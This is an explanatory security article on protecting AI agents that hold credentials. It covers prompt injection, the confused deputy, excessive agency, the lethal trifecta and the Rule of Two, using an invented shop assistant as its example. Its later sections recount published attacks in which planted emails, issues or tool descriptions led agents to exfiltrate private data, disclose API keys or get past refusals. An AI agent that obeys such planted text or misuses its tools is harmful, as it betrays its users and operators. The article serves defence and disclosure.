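# Securing AI agents that hold credentials against prompt injection, jailbreaks and tool-call abuse

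## How text can make an agent misuse its credentials

A language model is a program that takes text and produces the text likely to come next. An AI agent is a language model that other software runs in a loop, carrying out the actions the model proposes and feeding back the results. Agents answer mail, write code, look up orders and issue refunds. Most of this work requires credentials, which are secrets or tokens that make another system accept a request. Examples include passwords, session cookies and the API keys that programs use to identify themselves to each other. The operator of an agent is the company or person who sets it up and writes its standing instructions, and the user is whoever gives it tasks. Both want the credentials used only for their own purposes. That is hard to guarantee because an agent takes its directions as text, and much of the text it reads comes from people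 neither of them has reason to trust.

### One turn of an agent

Suppose a user asks an assistant with access to their mailbox to go through the morning's messages and answer anything urgent. Before the model responds, the surrounding software assembles one long text, called the context. It contains the operator's instructions, a description of each tool, and then the user's request. A tool is a function the model can request, and its description gives its name, purpose and arguments. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling*, these descriptions go into the system message, the part of the context that operators use for their own instructions. The steps below follow the outline in Anthropic's *How tool use works*, with the mailbox and its credential added.

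1. The software sends the context to the model.
2. The model answers with a tool call, a structured request to run a named function with certain arguments. Here it might ask for the function that reads the inbox, with today's date as the argument.
3. The software runs the function, which attaches the mailbox credential and sends a request to the mail service.
4. The software adds the result, in this case the text of the messages, to everything already in the context and sends the whole of it back to the model.
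5. The model asks for another call, perhaps one that sends a reply, or it gives a final answer. The loop ends when the answer contains no further call.

According to Anthropic, the model "never runs anything on its own". It receives each tool's description and results, but not the code that runs the tool. Developers can therefore keep the credential out of the model's context, and they should, because a model cannot reveal a key it has never received. The main danger remains, however. An attacker who can get the agent to propose the right call doesn't need the key, because the software that runs the call will attach it.

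Outside text comes in at step 4. A stranger's message enters the same context as the operator's instructions and the user's request, and it can contain commands. If the model makes its next tool call because of one of those commands rather than the user's request, nothing in the loop so far stops the call. The model's call contains an identifier, the tool's name and the input, according to Anthropic's *Handle tool calls*, but none of these fields records whose text prompted it.

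For web search and a few other tools, Anthropic's own servers run the loop, sometimes for several rounds, and the developer's software usually receives the record of the calls only after they have run. In those cases, only Anthropic can check a call before it runs.

An agent's tools may also belong to someone other than its operator. Many agents reach tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting language-model applications to outside data and tools. An MCP server offers the tools, and the agent's software connects to it. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports over 400 million monthly downloads of the protocol's developer kits, a fourfold rise within the year, and over 950 servers in the directory for Anthropic's own products. Downloads don't measure how many agents are running, but the standard is plainly in wide use. Whoever runs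 a server writes the descriptions of its tools, so MCP also exposes agents to more text from third parties. Under the specification, developers should treat these descriptions as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server, and must obtain the user's explicit consent before any tool runs, but the protocol itself cannot enforce either rule.

### What the receiving service can check

When the request reaches the mail service, the service checks the credential. Many services use OAuth, a standard that lets people give a program limited access to an account without sharing a password. Hardt (2012), in *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework*, gives the example of a printing service that needs a customer's private photos. If she gave the printing service her password for the photo site, it could also open everything else in her account. With OAuth, she approves the request with a server that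 the photo site trusts, and that server issues the printing service an access token, a string that stands for a specific scope and lifetime. The scope of a credential is the set of actions and resources for which it is valid, such as reading mail but not sending it.

A common kind of credential is the bearer token, which *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework: Bearer Token Usage* (Jones and Hardt, 2012) defines as a token that any party in possession of it can use. The program puts the token into its request, and the service does what the request asks if the token is valid. The standard has three error codes for refusals, which cover malformed requests, invalid tokens, and requests that need more privileges than the token carries. It has no code for a request that is well formed and within scope but contrary to the wishes of the token's owner. It is hard to see how it could, since the request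 contains nothing from which the service could work out those wishes. A tool call over MCP has the same limitation. The example request that the Model Context Protocol (2026) project published with its July release contains little more than the method, tool, arguments, protocol version and client software.

Jones and Hardt also list common threats to tokens. An attacker may forge or alter a token, read sensitive information out of it, present it to a service it wasn't issued for, or replay it. In each case, something is wrong with the token or with who holds it. When an agent is hijacked, meaning that it is carrying out an attacker's goal, the right program still presents a genuine token to the right service. Suppose that one of the morning's messages leads the assistant to forward the user's contracts to a stranger. If the token's scope allows forwarding, the mail service can't tell this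 request from one the user wanted. The service can still refuse requests outside the scope, so a token valid only for reading mail can't be used to forward any, which is why narrow credentials matter so much.

### Who writes the text

*Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (Willison, 2022) proposed the name "prompt injection" on 12 September 2022, before most agents existed and a day after Riley Goodside had published some examples. Goodside had told GPT-3, then OpenAI's language model for developers, to translate a text that itself contained an instruction. The model followed the instruction in the text, even when he added a warning that the text might contain directions meant to trick it. In Willison's view, this was a security problem because people who built software on GPT-3 joined their own instructions and a stranger's input into one string. Three days after he proposed the name,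 a recruitment company released a Twitter bot that replied automatically to posts about remote work, and the public quickly got it to say absurd and threatening things. The bot could only produce text, so the damage was limited to embarrassment.

In these early cases the attacker was the person typing. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) described attacks on an innocent user whose application fetches text that an attacker wrote, and called this indirect prompt injection. They built a chat application on OpenAI's models with tools for searching, fetching web pages, reading and sending email, and storing notes, and fed it prepared content so that no real system was harmed. In one demonstration, an incoming email led the assistant to read the user's address book and forward the same email, spreading it like a computer worm. In another, the assistant saved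 part of the attack in its notes, and when the user asked it to read them in a new session, it came under the attacker's influence again. The team also tested Bing Chat, Microsoft's search assistant, with text hidden in a web page on their own machine. Bing Chat's filters at the time cut off users who typed known attack prompts, but the same kind of prompt worked when it came from the page.

These demonstrations showed that such attacks were possible but did not measure how often they worked. Some worked poorly. For example, attacks on a code-completion tool lost much of their effect once the researchers embedded them in larger programs. The models involved are all long out of date, but it is still true that anyone who can put text where an agent will read it can attempt an attack, without having an account on the system or meeting the user.

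It therefore helps to sort the threats by attacker. A third party attacks through untrusted content, which is any text or image the agent reads that someone other than its operator or user could have written or altered, such as an incoming email, a web page, a shared document or a tool description from an unknown server. Indirect prompt injection, here called just "prompt injection", means planting instructions in such content so that an agent reading it acts for the attacker. Attackers often aim for exfiltration, which means moving private data to a place they can read.

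The user can also be the attacker. In direct prompt injection, the user types instructions meant to override the operator's. A jailbreak is user input that gets a model to do what its training or its operator's rules forbid. Greshake and colleagues describe the typical early form, an invented scenario in which the chatbot has no restrictions. The two terms overlap when the user is breaking an operator's rule, and writers use them loosely. A third party can also put jailbreak text in a web page, as in the Bing Chat tests.

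For an agent with credentials, third-party attackers and hostile users differ mainly in what they stand to gain. A stranger who hijacks a mail assistant gains powers over the mailbox that he never had, while the mailbox's owner, jailbreaking the same assistant, gains none that he lacked. A hostile user becomes dangerous when the agent holds authority that the user lacks, such as an operator's credential for paying refunds or reading other customers' records. Asking the user to confirm a suspicious call can stop a third party, but it doesn't help when the user is the attacker.

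Tool-call abuse occurs when an attacker gets an agent to use a tool it is permitted to use for a purpose the agent's owner did not intend. The term refers to this result, regardless of who the attacker is. The attacker does not need to override any instructions. For example, a customer who lies convincingly about a lost parcel may get a refund from an agent that is following its rules exactly. Agents also misuse tools without an attacker, either by mistake or because the model pursues its task by means nobody approved, but that is a different problem with its own literature.

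Work on these attacks often reports the attack success rate (ASR), which is the number of successful attacks divided by the number tried. The rate depends heavily on what counts as one attack. Suppose a tester writes 50 injections, runs each of them ten times, and succeeds in 25 of the 500 runs. The rate per run is 5%. If the 25 successes came from 25 different injections, half of the injections worked at least once, and a tester who counts each injection as one attack can report 50% from the same data. The rate depends just as much on whether the attacks were static (fixed beforehand) or adaptive (revised by the attacker in response to the particular model or defence). These figures mostly come from red-teaming, which means attacking one's own system to find its failures before others do.

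### The confused deputy

Security engineers called this kind of failure the "confused deputy" long before language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a story, which Hardy calls "nearly true", about a compiler at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. The compiler recorded statistics on its own use in a file in a system directory. To let it write that file, the staff gave it permission to write to any file in the directory, which also held the company's billing records. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and eventually one supplied the name of the billing file. The operating system checked the compiler's permission and allowed the write, so the debugging output replaced the billing records.

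Hardy attributed the fault to the compiler's two sources of authority, the user who started it and its own standing permission, because it had no way to keep them apart. He also observed that the code for the debugging output was correct when its programmers wrote it and became wrong when somebody later widened the compiler's permissions. Owners of agents can make the same mistake by giving an assistant that could only read mail a tool for sending it.

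Having the compiler check for forbidden file names would not have worked, because other files were also sensitive and some users had good reasons to write in that directory. Tymshare added a way for a program to declare which of its two authorities it was using, but then found applications that needed more than two. Hardy recommends using capabilities. A capability is a reference that both identifies a file and authorizes its holder to write to it. The user would give the compiler a capability for the output file, and the compiler would write there using only that capability, not its own permission for the system directory.

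An agent is a deputy of this sort. It holds authority from its operator or user and acts on text from people who lack that authority, and the service it calls checks only the authority. The attacker's position is different from that of Hardy's user, who started the compiler himself and borrowed the company's permissions. In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker doesn't start the agent and often borrows the authority of the user who did. Running every operation strictly on the user's authority would have protected Tymshare's billing data, but it wouldn't protect a mailbox, because the attacker wants to use the user's own authority over it.

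The deputies differ even more. A compiler has a fixed place for a file name, and its programmers can go through the code and tie each write to the proper authority. In an agent, the model chooses the tool and the arguments anew on every turn, from everything in the context. Even if the agent held capabilities instead of file names, a well-written message might still lead it to use the wrong one. Capabilities would limit the harm, since an agent cannot use one it does not hold, but they would not make its choices reliable. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, calls language models "inherently confusable" for this reason in his December 2025 post *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. A programmer can repair the classical confused deputy, but he argues that with a language model one can only reduce the risk and the impact.

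### Why the cure for SQL injection does not carry over

His post mainly warns against comparing prompt injection to SQL injection, a comparison many engineers find natural. SQL is the language programs use to query databases. A carelessly written program pastes whatever a visitor typed into a SQL command, so a visitor who types SQL instead of a name can add commands. Parameterised queries prevent this by sending the visitor's text to the database separately from the command, so the database never treats the text as a command. Willison drew the parallel in his first post and hoped for a similar interface to language models, with instructions in one parameter and data in another. By 16 September, he wrote in *I don’t know how to solve prompt injection* (Willison, 2022) that he knew how to beat SQL injection but had no idea how to beat prompt injection reliably.

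A database engine handles commands and values differently, but a language model receives instructions and data as a single sequence of tokens (fragments of text) and predicts the next token from all of them. In David C's example, a recruiter uses a system to score CVs, and a candidate hides a line in his CV telling the system to approve him. That line reaches the model in the same form as the recruiter's instruction. Developers can label the CV as data, but the label is also made of tokens. Training can give a model a strong tendency to follow such labels, but it can't guarantee that the model will treat the CV only as data, in the way that a parameterised query guarantees that a database will treat values only as data.

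Giving a model its instructions and its input through separate parameters does not by itself prevent prompt injection. One of OpenAI's models in 2022 took "instruction" and "input" separately, and Willison reported that attacks through the input still worked. In April 2023 he added that a parameterised prompt, which would keep instructions and data apart, looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, to build on the language model architecture of the time.

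A mail assistant also has to interpret the mail it handles, whereas a database can store a customer's name without interpreting it. The assistant's user may well want it to act on what a message asks, for example by accepting an invitation or sending a document that a colleague has requested. Whether a sentence in an email is information or a legitimate request depends on who wrote it and what the user intended, so even a perfect "data" label would not settle what the agent should do.

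The argument shows that the model can't guarantee resistance to attacks, but a model could still resist nearly all of them. How often current models fail has to be measured. The argument also applies only to the model itself. Software around the model can restore some of the separation between commands and data, and several agent designs do this, though they limit what the agent can do. David C is also cautious in his forecast, calling it "very possible" that nobody will ever fully mitigate prompt injection as programmers can mitigate SQL injection.

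He is firmer about current defences. Developers try to detect injections, train models to put instructions above anything in the data that resembles one, and mark the data as data. An injection detector is one example of a guardrail, a check outside the model that can block, alter or hold an input, output or tool call while the agent runs. He writes that all three methods impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that does not have one, and he advises buyers to beware of any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection. He also recalls that SQL injection, which engineers did learn to prevent, peaked only around 2010, more than a decade after its discovery, when much of the web already relied on SQL and few sites were protected.

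For an agent that calls tools, he defines the possible impact as the worst an attacker could do with direct access to those tools. He suggests that a language model may be the wrong technology for the job if the owner cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

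## Working out what a hijacked agent could do

An owner can start with David C's measure of impact, which is the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools. The owner lists the agent's tools and credentials, assumes that an attacker chooses every tool call from then on, and works out what those calls could do. Estimating how likely an attacker is to gain that control is a separate and harder problem, because nobody can list all the texts that might sway the model.

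The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a nonprofit that publishes free security guidance, recommends the same assumption. In its August 2026 list of risks, quoted in Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), OWASP tells developers to "stop trying to build a model that cannot be fooled" and to build the surrounding system so that nothing important breaks when someone fools the model.

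### Making the inventory

The work has five steps.

1. List every source of text or images that reaches the model, and who could write to each. Attachments, tool results, tool descriptions written by other companies, and notes the agent keeps between sessions are easy to forget.
2. List every function the agent can call, including those that came bundled with a connector and that nobody asked for.
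3. Find the credential behind each function, and look up its scope in the service that issued it.
4. Write down the worst use of each function and whether the owner could undo it.
5. Pair each source with each harmful action that text from it could set off.

The third step often turns up surprises, because a tool's credential may allow much more than its description suggests. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* describes a tool meant only to read data, whose database account can also change and delete records. If the tool accepts whatever query the model writes, an attacker who controls the call can delete records. In another OWASP example, a tool for reading the current user's documents logs in with an account that can open every user's documents.

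### The example: a shop's support assistant

Later sections return to this invented example. An online shop runs an assistant that reads 200 customer emails a day, answers them, and issues refunds without asking anyone. The shop is the operator, and its support staff, who gave the assistant its standing task, are the users. Customers are third parties, so their emails are untrusted content. The assistant handles each email in a new session and keeps no notes, but it can search the mailbox for earlier messages. It also looks up help articles, which the shop keeps in one of its code repositories.

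The assistant has three credentials: a mailbox token that can read and send email, a repository token that can read and change files in all 40 company repositories, and a payments key that can refund any order. An outside company wrote the repository connector, which includes a file-editing function the assistant doesn't need.

| Function | Credential | What the job requires | What the credential allows | Worst use | Can the shop undo it? |
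|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read mail | Mailbox token | Messages from the customer it is answering | Every message in the mailbox | Collect other customers' addresses and complaints | Not once the data has left |
| Send mail | Mailbox token | Replies to that customer | Any message to anyone | Send private data to an attacker, or fraudulent mail to customers | No |
| Read files | Repository token | Help articles in one repository | All files in 40 repositories | Collect source code and any passwords left in it | Not once the data has left |
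| Change files | Repository token | Nothing | Changes in 40 repositories | Put malicious code into the shop's website | The files, yes; the effects of code that has already run, no |
| Refund an order | Payments key | Refunds for that customer's orders | Refunds for any order | Refund thousands of orders | Only if customers pay the money back |

Outside text reaches this assistant from three sources. Anyone can send it an email. Some of the repositories contain code and documentation copied from outside projects, whose maintainers could alter them. The connector's vendor writes the descriptions of its functions. The worst uses in the table fall into five kinds of harm: leaked customer data, leaked code, fraudulent mail, altered code and false refunds. Because all text enters one context and the model can call any function, any of the three sources could lead to any of the five harms, making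 15 combinations.

Some of these pairs are more urgent than others. To attack through an outside project, someone must get a change accepted there and then wait for the shop to copy it, but an email is free to send and attracts little notice among 200 others. The pair of customer email and refund is probably the worst, because it takes a single tool call and the money is hard to recover. Refunds in this example go back to the card that paid, so a thief would refund his own orders after receiving the goods. An attacker who only wanted to do damage could refund everyone's orders.

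### Excess function, permission and autonomy

Comparing what the job requires with what the credential allows shows where the assistant has more power than it needs. OWASP calls this excessive agency and defines it as the vulnerability that lets unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated model output cause damage. The definition covers bad output from any cause, including mistakes and attacks. OWASP traces excessive agency to three causes, and the shop's assistant has all of them.

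Excess function means the agent can call functions its job doesn't involve, such as the one for changing files. Excess permission means a credential allows more than the job requires. For example, the assistant only needs to read one repository, but its token can change 40. Excess autonomy means the agent takes high-impact actions without anyone's approval, as the assistant does with refunds.

Removing an unneeded power in more than one of these ways is worthwhile. If the shop only hides the function for changing files, the token can still change them, and a later update to the connector might bring the function back. If the shop also replaces the token with a read-only one, the repository service will reject the change whatever functions the connector offers.

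OWASP illustrates this with an assistant that summarises its user's mail through a tool that can also send mail. An incoming email leads it to search the mailbox for sensitive information and forward what it finds. A read-only tool, a read-only OAuth token or a rule that the user must press "send" would have prevented the theft. The shop has fewer choices, because answering mail and paying refunds are the assistant's job. Even after the shop removes every unneeded function and permission, a stranger's email can still lead the assistant to send mail or pay out money.

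### The lethal trifecta

A quick test for the risk of data theft is whether the agent's remaining powers include all three capabilities listed in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025): access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. An attacker needs all three, because planted text supplies the instruction, the agent fetches the data, and the outgoing channel delivers it. If the owner removes any one of them, the theft fails.

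The third is the hardest to find in an inventory because, as Willison points out, any tool that can make a web request can send out stolen data, even if it only loads an image or shows the user a link. He lists 17 products in which researchers found this kind of hole between April 2023 and June 2025, including ChatGPT, Slack and Microsoft 365 Copilot. The vendors promptly fixed almost all of them, usually by closing the outgoing channel. People who mix tools from different makers have no vendor to do this for them, and Willison advises them to avoid the combination entirely.

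The shop's mailbox token provides all three capabilities by itself. Customers' messages are both private data and untrusted content, and the token also lets the assistant send mail. Removing the other two credentials would leave the trifecta in place. The repository token adds source code to what an attacker could steal. If any of the 40 repositories is public, the assistant could also leak stolen data by writing it to a file there. Willison describes a similar case, an MCP server for GitHub that could read public issues, access private repositories and publish proposed changes.

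An attacker who writes in as a customer can receive stolen data in the assistant's reply, even if the assistant can write only to the customer whose email it is answering. That restriction would stop it from mailing customer data to any other address.

Suppose instead that the assistant only drafts replies, staff send them, and the shop has blocked every other route for data to leave. This breaks the trifecta, but an email can still lead the assistant to refund every order or put malicious code into the website, because neither requires data to leave. Willison wrote in November 2025 that the trifecta covers only exfiltration and that other attacks on agents with tools can be nastier.

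### The Agents Rule of Two

He made that remark while reviewing a rule that covers more. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), published on 31 October, starts from the view that nobody can yet reliably detect and refuse prompt injection. Until somebody can, an agent should have no more than two of these properties within a session:

- [A] it can process untrustworthy inputs;
- [B] it can access sensitive systems or private data;
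- [C] it can change state or communicate externally.

Changing state means altering something, for example by overwriting a file or paying out money. A new session starts with a fresh context. If a task needs all three properties in one session, the agent shouldn't run autonomously, and at a minimum a person or some other reliable check must approve what it does. Meta adapted the idea from the Chromium browser's *The Rule Of 2*, which tells programmers to pick no more than two of untrustworthy inputs, an unsafe programming language and high privilege.

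The shop's assistant has all three of Meta's properties, so the shop must remove one or supervise the assistant. Meta works through the same choice for an imaginary personal assistant called Email-Bot. To remove [A], Email-Bot would read mail only from trustworthy senders, such as close friends. A shop can't choose its customers this way, and even a private mailbox would be less protected than it seems, because an email worm like the one Greshake and colleagues demonstrated would arrive from somebody the user knows. Removing [B] would mean working without real customer data, which is fine for a test but wouldn't let the assistant answer customers.

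That leaves [C], so the assistant would draft each reply and refund, and an employee would approve it. At one minute each, 200 replies would take three hours and twenty minutes a day, and an employee who has approved thousands of harmless drafts may stop reading them. Meta concedes that a design can satisfy the rule and still fail if a user blindly confirms a warning. Meta also allows an agent to change configuration within a session. For instance, an agent could browse the internet first, then permanently lose the ability to communicate before it opens internal systems.

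Willison (2025) liked the rule, but in *New prompt injection papers* he objected to Meta's diagram, which marked every combination of two properties as "safe". He argued that an agent with [A] and [C] can do harm without access to any private system or data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that [B] covers every sensitive system, private or not. An agent without [B] can write and communicate freely, but only where it can't affect anything that matters to its user's security, such as in a sealed-off test environment. Meta also changed the label from "safe" to "lower risk".

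The reply covers the refund attack, because a payments service is clearly a sensitive system, but the result then depends on how the owner classifies each system. A shop that took [B] to mean confidential data might decide that an assistant with only the payments key has [A] and [C] but not [B], and let it pay refunds unsupervised. The column of worst uses is a better guide to whether an agent has [B] than the confidentiality of the data.

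The limit to one session leaves another gap. Starting a fresh session doesn't remove [A] if the agent can read its old notes, because the notes may contain part of an earlier attack, as they did in one of the demonstrations by Greshake and colleagues. The shop's assistant has no notes, but its mailbox poses a similar risk, since an attack email stays there and a later search may bring it up.

The rule also does not distinguish between amounts, so a key that can refund any order and a key with a £20 limit both count as access to a sensitive system. Meta therefore presents the rule as a supplement to least privilege, the principle of giving each program only the permissions it needs. The rule also excludes some harms, such as agents' mistakes and false information in their answers. For the shop, false information becomes a serious risk once staff approve refunds, because an attacker's email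 might lead the assistant to give the employee a false account of the order. Evoke Security (2025) calls the rule a good starting point but not enough, and recommends mapping every data source, agent, model and tool. The company sells security for AI agents, but the gaps above support its conclusion.

### Checking the inventory against OWASP's lists

An inventory can only include what its author thought of, so it helps to compare it with other people's lists, such as the two that OWASP maintains. The Top 10 for LLM Applications, which OWASP (2026) revised in August, covers large language models (LLMs) as components of software. The Top 10 for Agentic Applications, from December 2025, covers models that act through tools.

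The order of the first list is a poor guide to how often each problem occurs. According to Invicti, a vote among practitioners makes up three-quarters of the weighting, and 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases, 6,639 of them detailed enough to classify, make up the rest. Prompt injection came first in the vote but would have missed the top ten on incidents alone. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* quotes OWASP's explanation that teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database. That may be right, but the count would also be low if attackers seldom tried injection, or if victims failed to notice or report it. Excessive agency rose from sixth place to third, with the vote and the incidents in agreement.

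Three lower entries raise questions that the shop's inventory has missed:

- Improper output handling, in tenth place, now includes programs that automatically fetch outside resources mentioned in a model's output. If the screen on which staff review drafts loads images, a draft could leak customer data before anyone presses "send".
- Hidden context exposure, in eighth, concerns material that the user doesn't see, such as the operator's instructions and the descriptions of tools. OWASP advises developers to assume that outsiders can discover all of it, so none of it should be secret.
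- Unbounded consumption, in sixth, includes attacks that trigger expensive computation at almost no cost to the attacker. A flood of long emails could run up a large bill for the shop without hijacking anything.

The agentic list is closer to the shop's situation. The table below applies each of its ten entries to the example. The entries are shortened from the definitions in Microsoft's *Addressing the OWASP Top 10 Risks in Agentic AI*.

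| Entry | Meaning | In the shop's assistant |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Agent goal hijack | Planted text redirects the agent | Customer emails; outside text in the repositories |
| 2. Tool misuse and exploitation | A legitimate tool does harm | Refunds and outgoing mail |
| 3. Identity and privilege abuse | Inherited credentials give unauthorised access | One customer's email can lead to every customer's messages |
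| 4. Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities | Somebody tampers with a third-party component | The repository connector |
| 5. Unexpected code execution | Text leads to running code | The assistant runs none, but the website runs code it can change |
| 6. Memory and context poisoning | False or hostile text stays in storage | Old attack emails in the mailbox |
| 7. Insecure inter-agent communication | Attackers forge or alter messages between agents | Not applicable to a single agent |
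| 8. Cascading failures | One fault spreads through connected systems | A bad change to code that several systems share |
| 9. Human–agent trust exploitation | People approve what they shouldn't | Staff who rely on the assistant's account of an order |
| 10. Rogue agents | The agent drifts from its purpose or comes under someone else's control | The same worst uses, possibly with no attacker |

According to OWASP (2025), over 100 researchers, practitioners and companies contributed to this list. The evidence for its entries is uneven. In *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025) present the entries as responses to real incidents, but their announcement cites an incident for only six of the ten. It cites none for privilege abuse, communication between agents, cascading failures or misplaced human trust. Privilege abuse matters a good deal to the shop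 because its credentials are far too broad, and so does misplaced trust, because the shop's best option under the Rule of Two is to have staff approve what the assistant proposes.

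## How an attacker obtains a harmful tool call

An attacker who knows what an agent could do still has to get the model to propose the harmful call. Researchers have done this with several widely used products, usually by putting text where the agent would read it during an ordinary task. The cases below are demonstrations, and in most of them the researchers told the vendor before publishing.

### Content that a tool fetches

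In February 2025 OpenAI launched Deep Research, a mode of ChatGPT that spends up to half an hour collecting material and then writes a report. Users could connect it to Gmail and other accounts, and it could open web pages. *ShadowLeak*, by the security company Radware, describes how the company's researchers used this combination to extract personal data from a mailbox.

The mailbox held a genuine message with an employee's name and address, and a message from the attacker that looked like routine business but contained instructions to the agent. The formatting of the attacker's message could hide these instructions from a human reader. The attack took effect when the user asked Deep Research to go through the day's emails for information about a new employee. The agent read both messages, then used its browsing tool to request a page from the attacker's server, with the employee's details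 encoded in the web address. The agent needed only the Gmail access that the user had granted, because requesting a web page required no credential.

The agent refused the early versions of the attack, which simply told it to send the data. The researchers kept revising the message, guided partly by the reasoning the agent displayed, until it worked in every repeated test. They found it fairly easy to convince the model that the task was legitimate and much harder to get it to open a suspicious address. The model's training made the attack somewhat harder, but an attacker can test messages on their own account and send the victim only the version that works.

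The victim's employer could hardly have noticed the theft. According to Radware's *ShadowLeak* (2025), a shorter advisory on the same flaw, the request came from OpenAI's servers, so the data never crossed the company's own network, where its monitoring tools could have detected it. Radware reported the flaw on 18 June 2025, and OpenAI fixed it in early August. Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data* reports that OpenAI stopped ChatGPT from modifying the addresses it opens, so it could no longer add stolen data to a link.

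Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office programs, had a similar flaw, but the data left by a different route. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) analyses an attack that the security company Aim Labs discovered in January 2025. Copilot could read any mail and files the user could read, but it couldn't send email. When the user asked about an internal matter, Copilot retrieved the attacker's email along with the company's documents. It then wrote an answer containing a link to an image, with confidential details in the image's address. The user's program sent out those details when it tried to load the image. The attack got past Microsoft's classifier for injected instructions, its filter for external links and its list of sites from which the program could load content. It got past the list by using a Microsoft service that was on it.

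The difference between the two attacks matters when deciding where to put checks. In ShadowLeak, the agent made a harmful tool call, which software that inspects calls could have stopped. In EchoLeak, the agent only looked things up and wrote an answer, and the program that displayed the answer completed the attack.

Microsoft fixed the EchoLeak flaw on its own servers in May 2025 and published it on 11 June, saying it had no evidence that anyone had exploited it. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of prompt injection causing concrete data theft in a production system. Willison instead described it as an extended variant of an attack that had already turned up in a dozen products.

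Radware soon found a way around OpenAI's fix for ShadowLeak. *ZombieAgent* describes a second group of flaws, which Radware reported on 26 September 2025. The basic attack again began with an email in a connected mailbox, but this time ChatGPT leaked the data by opening links exactly as the attacker had written them. Radware notes that any connected service, such as Outlook, Google Drive, Slack or GitHub, can both bring in the attacker's text and supply the data to steal. In one variant, the agent collected addresses from the inbox, and the attacker's server mailed the same message to each one. This resembles the email worm of Greshake and colleagues, but the agent doesn't need permission to send mail.

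OpenAI fixed these flaws on 16 December. According to *ChatGPT falls to new data-pilfering attack*, ChatGPT now refuses to open a link from an email unless it appears in a well-known public index or the user supplied it in the chat. An earlier fix had restricted what the agent could do to an address. The new one looks sturdier because an attacker has to get his server into the index or his link into the user's message. Neither fix makes the model less likely to follow instructions in an email, so an attacker may still be able to use a different tool.

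### Issues, comments and pull requests

Coding agents routinely read text written by strangers. On GitHub, the largest host for shared code, anyone with an account can open an issue (a bug report or request) on a public repository, and can usually comment or propose a change (a pull request).

Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) reports an attack on an agent connected to GitHub's official MCP server. The agent ran in Claude Desktop on Claude 4 Opus, then a very new model. The researchers set up an account with one public repository and several private ones, and planted an issue in the public one. The user then asked the agent to look at the open issues. After reading the planted issue, the agent fetched information from the private repositories and published it in a pull request on the public one. The pull request included the name of a private project, the user's plan to move to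 South America, and the user's salary.

The attack needed only one credential. According to heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server*, the server works on the user's account, so the agent can reach everything the user can. Invariant Labs found no error in the server's code and concluded that GitHub couldn't solve the problem by patching the server. Claude Desktop asked the user to approve each tool call by default, and an attentive user might have stopped the attack at the second or third request. But Invariant Labs says many users choose "Always Allow" and stop watching. The company recommends limiting the agent to one repository per session and sells software that enforces this.

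In that case the attacker obtained private data but never saw the GitHub token. Aonan Guan, a security engineer, targeted the credentials themselves, with help from researchers at Johns Hopkins University. SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* reports his results, which he published in April 2026. The agents he attacked run on GitHub Actions, a service that starts programs automatically when something happens in a repository, such as someone opening a pull request. Two of the three agents read his text automatically, but GitHub's Copilot Agent read it only after someone assigned it the issue containing the text.

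| Agent | What it read | What resulted | What the vendor did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review | The title of a pull request | It ran commands and revealed credentials in its security findings or the job's log | Rated the flaw critical, blocked one tool and paid $100 |
| Google's Gemini CLI Action | An issue's title and comments | It disclosed a complete API key | Added warnings to the agent's standing instructions and paid $1,337 |
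| GitHub's Copilot Agent | A comment hidden in an issue | It exposed secrets in spite of three extra protections | Called the flaw a known limitation of the architecture and paid $500 |

Guan says in his post, which ThreatCluster reproduces, that the Gemini agent published the key where anyone could see it. He says the three protections around Copilot are a filter on the agent's environment, a scanner for secrets and a network firewall.

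These attacks show that keeping a key out of the model's context doesn't always protect it. The agents could run commands on the machine where the keys were stored, so a command could fetch a key that nobody had put in the prompt. A stolen key is also worse than a single harmful call, because the attacker can use it from their own computer, for anything within its scope, until the owner revokes it or it expires.

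Guan doubts that the repairs fix the underlying cause. He told SecurityWeek that Google's agent still has the same tools as before, and that his attack on Anthropic's agent would still work in principle with different wording, although he had not attempted a full bypass. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties* reports that none of the three companies published an advisory or assigned a CVE, the public identifier administrators use to track vulnerabilities. People running older versions therefore had no official notice that they were at risk.

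By August 2026, a single malicious issue could still make coding agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI run an attacker's code or leak credentials, according to eSecurity Planet's *Black Hat 2026*. All three companies released mitigations, and this time Anthropic assigned a CVE.

### Tool descriptions

An agent reads its tools' descriptions before it fetches anything, so a hostile MCP server can put instructions in the descriptions it supplies. Because all the descriptions share one context, the description of a trivial function can affect how the model uses another party's mailbox or payments service. The attack may work without the agent calling the hostile tool.

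Invariant Labs calls this tool poisoning and contrasts it with the GitHub attack, in which every tool was trustworthy. The company had already demonstrated it against an agent connected to WhatsApp. A user's approval gives limited protection, because the server can change a tool's description after the user approves it. Software can catch the change by comparing each new description with the approved one, but this doesn't help if the original was hostile and nobody noticed.

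In the shop's case, the company that wrote the repository connector, or anyone who broke into its systems, could do this. If they reworded the description of the function that reads help articles, the assistant might email source code to an outside address. The shop's staff would still see the same connector under the same name, and the assistant would send the email using the mailbox token, which the connector's vendor never held.

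### Stored memory

An agent that keeps notes can carry an injected instruction into later sessions, as Greshake and colleagues demonstrated. Security researchers call this memory poisoning.

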